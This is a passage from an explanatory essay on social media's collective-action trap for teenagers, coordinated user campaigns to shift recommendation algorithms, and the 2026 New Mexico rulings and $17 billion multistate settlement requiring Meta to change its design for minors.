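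The trap also comes from popularity, not from how posts are ranked. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues give luxury brands as another example, since people who don't own them may seem to have low status. An Instagram that showed posts strictly in chronological order might trap students just as much. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people need to act together than that anyone has manipulated them.

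### How many have to leave

The same example can be used to work out when a joint exit would hold. Let s be the share of Maria's friends who have left, and suppose the value of staying falls steadily from 10 to 0 as they go, while the value of being off the app rises from −20 to 15. Leaving is better for her if

−20 + 35s > 10 − 10s

which is true once more than two-thirds of her friends have gone. Below that point, anyone who leaves has a reason to come back. Above it, the people who remain have a reason to follow.

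When parents pledge to keep their children off a platform, the first family's child loses the most if the pledge binds each family as soon as it signs. The pledge is more likely to hold if it takes effect only when enough families in the class have signed. A school phone ban avoids this problem because no family has to go first, but it doesn't cover the evenings, when children spend hours on a feed.

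Age limits apply the same idea to a whole country. Australia's ban for under-16s on a list of named platforms took effect on 10 December 2025, and France approved a ban for under-15s in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. A ban could free a fifteen-year-old from the trap, but only if her friends obey it too. With the numbers above, if half of them get round the ban and she doesn't, she drops from 10 to −2.5.

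The number of accounts a platform closes is therefore a poor measure of success. It would be more useful to know how much of each group of friends left, and whether those who left moved to an app that isn't on the list. Evaluators should also ask the teenagers how they would have chosen to spend the time, because some of them will have lost something they had good reason to watch, such as an astronomy channel.

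### Users who rate together

People who want to stay on a platform can try to change what it recommends. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses these authors. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) work out when such organising succeeds.

The model treats the platform's data as a grid of ratings, including likes, comments and views, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The software can't observe every rating, so it detects the strongest patterns and misses the weak ones. Mathematicians call a pattern's strength its singular value. When separate groups each rate one item, this equals the rating multiplied by the square root of the number of people who gave it.

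Suppose 100 readers rate a bestseller at 4, and 16 others rate a niche novel at 5. The patterns have strengths of 4 × √100 = 40 and 5 × √16 = 20. If the software misses anything weaker than 22, it never learns that the 16 like the novel, and it recommends the bestseller to everyone. Now 50 of the bestseller's readers agree to rate the novel as well:

| Rating the 50 give the novel | Strength of the weaker pattern | Who gets which book |
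|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | Everyone gets the bestseller |
| 2 | 21.4 | Everyone gets the bestseller |
| 3 | 22.7 | The 16 get the novel, and the 50 still get the bestseller |
| 5 | 25.0 | The 16 get the novel, but so do the 50 |

The 50 users have to exaggerate their rating of the novel, but not too much. If they rate it above the bestseller, the software classifies them as fans of the novel.

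The campaign raises total ratings in the example from 480 to 630, a 31% gain for a platform that profits from engagement. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a protest consisting of extra activity benefits any platform whose payoff is the sum of all ratings. Such a platform has little reason to stop the campaign. It has much more reason to oppose one in which users agree not to reply to insults, since that would lower engagement.

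For the same reason, rating together is a limited kind of resistance. It gives the 16 a better feed but takes more of the other readers' time.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with real records from Goodreads, a site where readers log their books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult titles, then trained it again on altered records. In the altered version, 80% of the readers who mostly liked the 30 most popular books had also added niche ones. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, but smaller efforts may be common. In a survey of 100 users, 32 said they had interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

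### From a leak to a courtroom

Whistleblowers have had a larger measurable effect than any of these campaigns, though it took five years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023 (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified at the trial in August 2026 that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their well-being.

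Internal documents made insiders' accounts harder to dismiss. According to EPIC, a privacy campaign group, the states relied heavily on internal research that Meta had to hand over during the lawsuit. Outside researchers can rarely get such material by asking. Some of it concerns the features that keep people on a feed. A May 2020 presentation quoted in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) contains a diagram with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". A 2022 presentation estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

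### What the courts have ordered

Four results in 2026 involved large sums of money, but only two of them require Meta to change its products:

| Result | Who benefits from design changes | Main changes | Feed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, March: $375 million | Nobody directly | None | Untouched |
| Los Angeles jury, March: $6 million | Nobody directly | None | Untouched |
| New Mexico judge, August: $567 million | Under-18s in New Mexico | Monthly time cap, notification curfews, hidden like counts | Untouched, though the state asked for changes |
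| Settlement, August: up to about $17 billion | Under-18s in 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | Daily limit, overnight block, notification curfews, hidden like counts | Teenagers can switch to a feed that isn't personalised |

The New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled people about its platforms' risks, under the state's Unfair Practices Act. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many under-18s in the state used the platform but would not have if they had been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

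This is close to asking whether a platform still holds people's attention after disclosure. Meta's data showed about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, so the jury's figure, which is an estimate rather than a measurement, equals roughly two in five of them. Lessons about platforms have changed what people know more reliably than what they do.

In the negligence verdict mentioned earlier, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for an "addictive" design that contributed to the declining mental health of a 20-year-old plaintiff, according to Stocktonia, a local news site. A verdict for one person can't change the default for everyone, but it shows other plaintiffs that they might win.

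### New Mexico's factory

In the second part of the New Mexico case, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares. Meta's lawyers argued that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but may not close it or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it against Meta, writing that the platforms were the factory and that psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation were the pollution.

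On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards cleaning it up, $420 million of it for treatment. He also ordered design changes for under-18s, who may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta must silence their push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, and hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. It must also stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors, but that rule covers what chatbots talk about and would not stop them from sending a clingy reply when a user says goodbye.

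The cap works out at about three hours a day. It would limit the heaviest users, but a girl who spends ninety minutes a day on Instagram and wishes she spent thirty wouldn't notice it. The notification curfew probably reaches more people, and Meta's own diagram suggests it would reduce use.

The state had also asked Biedscheid to ban infinite scroll and autoplay. An expert witness had testified that people inside Meta regarded both as dark patterns, and the judge agreed that they contribute to problematic use. He declined to ban them, partly because they are common across the industry and changing them at one company would "risk competitively damaging Meta's platforms to an unreasonable extent" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He was also concerned that, because they affect how content appears, an order might conflict with the First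 Amendment's protection of free speech. Biedscheid thought legislators or regulators should deal with them.

Biedscheid also refused to order changes to ranking. Fortune (2026) reported before the hearing that New Mexico wanted recommendation algorithms for minors to optimise for what the state called "integrity" instead of engagement. Biedscheid called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". This criticism is fair, because an engineer can't put "integrity" into a ranking formula until somebody defines it. A court could more easily check compliance with a narrower order, such as one that forbids Meta to keep recommending a topic after a user has asked for less of it.

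Teenagers may wait some time for the safeguards. Meta plans to appeal, and the order sets no deadline for introducing them, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

### The settlement with 47 states

The states' own trial against Meta began in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later with a settlement, which the judge approved the same day (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). New Mexico, Texas and Florida did not join. Meta denies the allegations.

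Under its settlement with the states, Meta will limit under-18s to two hours a day, block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and send them no notifications overnight or during school hours, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Only a parent can lift the limit or the block. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. These limits are on by default, which matters because teenagers rarely choose them. At the trial, the states accused the head of Instagram of publicly promoting a "Take a Break" reminder that very few teenagers used, according to *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026).

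The settlement goes further than Biedscheid did on the feed, though mostly by offering a choice. Teenagers will be able to switch off autoplay and personalised ranking, and EPIC notes that parents can require either change. Meta will also have to show prompts with clear options for both, according to *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta that requires design changes*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Prompts are better than a switch buried in a menu, but the ranking formula stays the same for adults and for teenagers who tap past the prompts.

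New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement was weaker than his state's order. Its time limit is stricter, though, because two hours a day comes to about 60 hours a month, compared with New Mexico's cap of 90. A daily limit also prevents a six-hour Saturday, which a monthly cap allows. But parents can lift the settlement's limit, which New Mexico's order doesn't let them do. Which version helps more probably depends on how long parents can keep refusing a teenager who wants more time.

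Neither version accounts for what the teenager would choose on reflection. A time limit cuts dieting and astronomy videos alike. It may also shift her use elsewhere, as happened with about half the time that adults saved in the Digital Addiction experiment.

The settlement tries to address that last problem. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the overnight block grows to nine hours. About 30% of the money also depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making matching payments. Companies are in a trap like the students', because one that lets its users go early loses them to its rivals. These terms give the states and Meta a shared interest in getting the rivals to agree. Meta's chief legal officer has said that success depends on the other platforms following. TikTok and YouTube have less to gain by agreeing, unless they expect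 to lose in court.

The money is unlikely to change Meta's incentives much. The full $17 billion, spread over ten years, is $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Other lawsuits could add to the cost. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the settlement leaves the personal-injury and school-district lawsuits open.

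Massachusetts expects teenagers to receive the protections within four to six months of the settlement, between late December 2026 and late February 2027. Nobody can measure their effect before then. Three states stayed out of the settlement, so researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in the states that joined, provided Meta doesn't make the same changes everywhere.

### Free expression

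Critics of the lawsuits fear that officials will use claims about "design" to punish platforms for what people say on them. Section 230, a federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) argues that the New Mexico verdict gives authorities a way around that law. The worry has some basis in that case, because much of the harm came from adults who used the platforms to find and exploit children.

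Courts have mostly replied that a company's own design is not someone else's speech. Biedscheid relied on earlier cases against TikTok and Snapchat. In one, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from claims over a filter that displayed users' speed and, together with the app's rewards, encouraged dangerous behaviour. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court ruled that Section 230 doesn't shield Meta from state claims about design.

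Biedscheid's version of this reply contains a tension. He held that Section 230 does not protect Meta from liability because the case was about design, not content. He then declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because they would affect how content appears and might violate Section 230. If these features count as design when the court decides liability, it is hard to see why they count as content when it chooses a remedy. Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms* is more generous, and suggests that his restraint might please people who had worried about Section 230.

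Judges also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects algorithmic ranking. In November 2025, Meta sued California over the state's restrictions on personalised feeds. According to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), a federal appeals court had ruled that such a challenge required the company itself to take part. On 5 August 2026, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. The next day, Judge Biedscheid concluded that an order to change Meta's ranking would probably violate the First Amendment.

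The free-speech objection is much stronger against some remedies than others. An order to rank posts for "integrity" would require someone to decide which posts have it, and a state attorney general is a bad choice for that job. Requiring a pause after an hour or silencing notifications at 2 a.m. carries little of this risk, because these measures apply whatever the content is.

### Whether the platforms caused the harm

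Among New Mexico pupils in grades 9 to 12, persistent sadness or hopelessness was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013. Meta argued that many things affect teenagers' mental health, and the court accepted this, mentioning abuse, violence, poor neighbourhoods and a shortage of care in its findings. The rise began as social media spread, but that timing can't separate the effect of social media from the effects of these other causes.

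The state therefore relied on an estimate by Zachary Ward, an expert in health science. He calculated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 in New Mexico has a mental health concern that would not exist without social media. These children make up 21% of those with any mental health concern. By his estimate, about 476 pupils in a school of 1,000 would have a concern, 100 of them because of social media.

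Even by the state's own estimate, most of the crisis has causes other than social media. The estimate covers social media as a whole, not Instagram or infinite scroll in particular. Nobody can observe a New Mexico without social media, so any such estimate depends on assumptions about how else children who use it more differ from those who use it less. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge found the expert's own presentation of the data incomplete.

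Biedscheid held that Meta needn't be the only cause of the harm, as long as its platforms were a substantial factor, and that a company can't escape responsibility because the children it harmed were already vulnerable. He also reduced the fund to reflect Meta's share of the market. This is a reasonable way to decide who pays, but the judgment doesn't show whether removing autoplay would make teenagers less depressed.

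Part of the case for changing a platform's design doesn't depend on evidence that it harms health. A girl who loses two hours she wanted for something else has a complaint even if she stays healthy. American courts have rarely had reason to consider that complaint, because the laws states have sued under deal with deception and public harm.

### Small services

Design rules may also hurt services much smaller than Meta. Age checks, auditors and lawyers cost about as much for a hobbyists' forum as for a mid-sized company, but only the company can spread the cost over millions of users. A forum that fears a lawsuit over its "next page" button might close. Meta, which can afford these costs, has urged its competitors to adopt the same standard.

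So far the orders bind only Meta, and the settlement's conditions are aimed at TikTok and YouTube. Lawmakers who extend them could exempt small services, as the EU does by reserving its strictest platform duties for the largest. But an exemption by size would also cover a new, fast-growing small app that is very hard to stop using. A rule that applied only to particular features could cover that app while requiring no changes from a forum with numbered pages and no autoplay.
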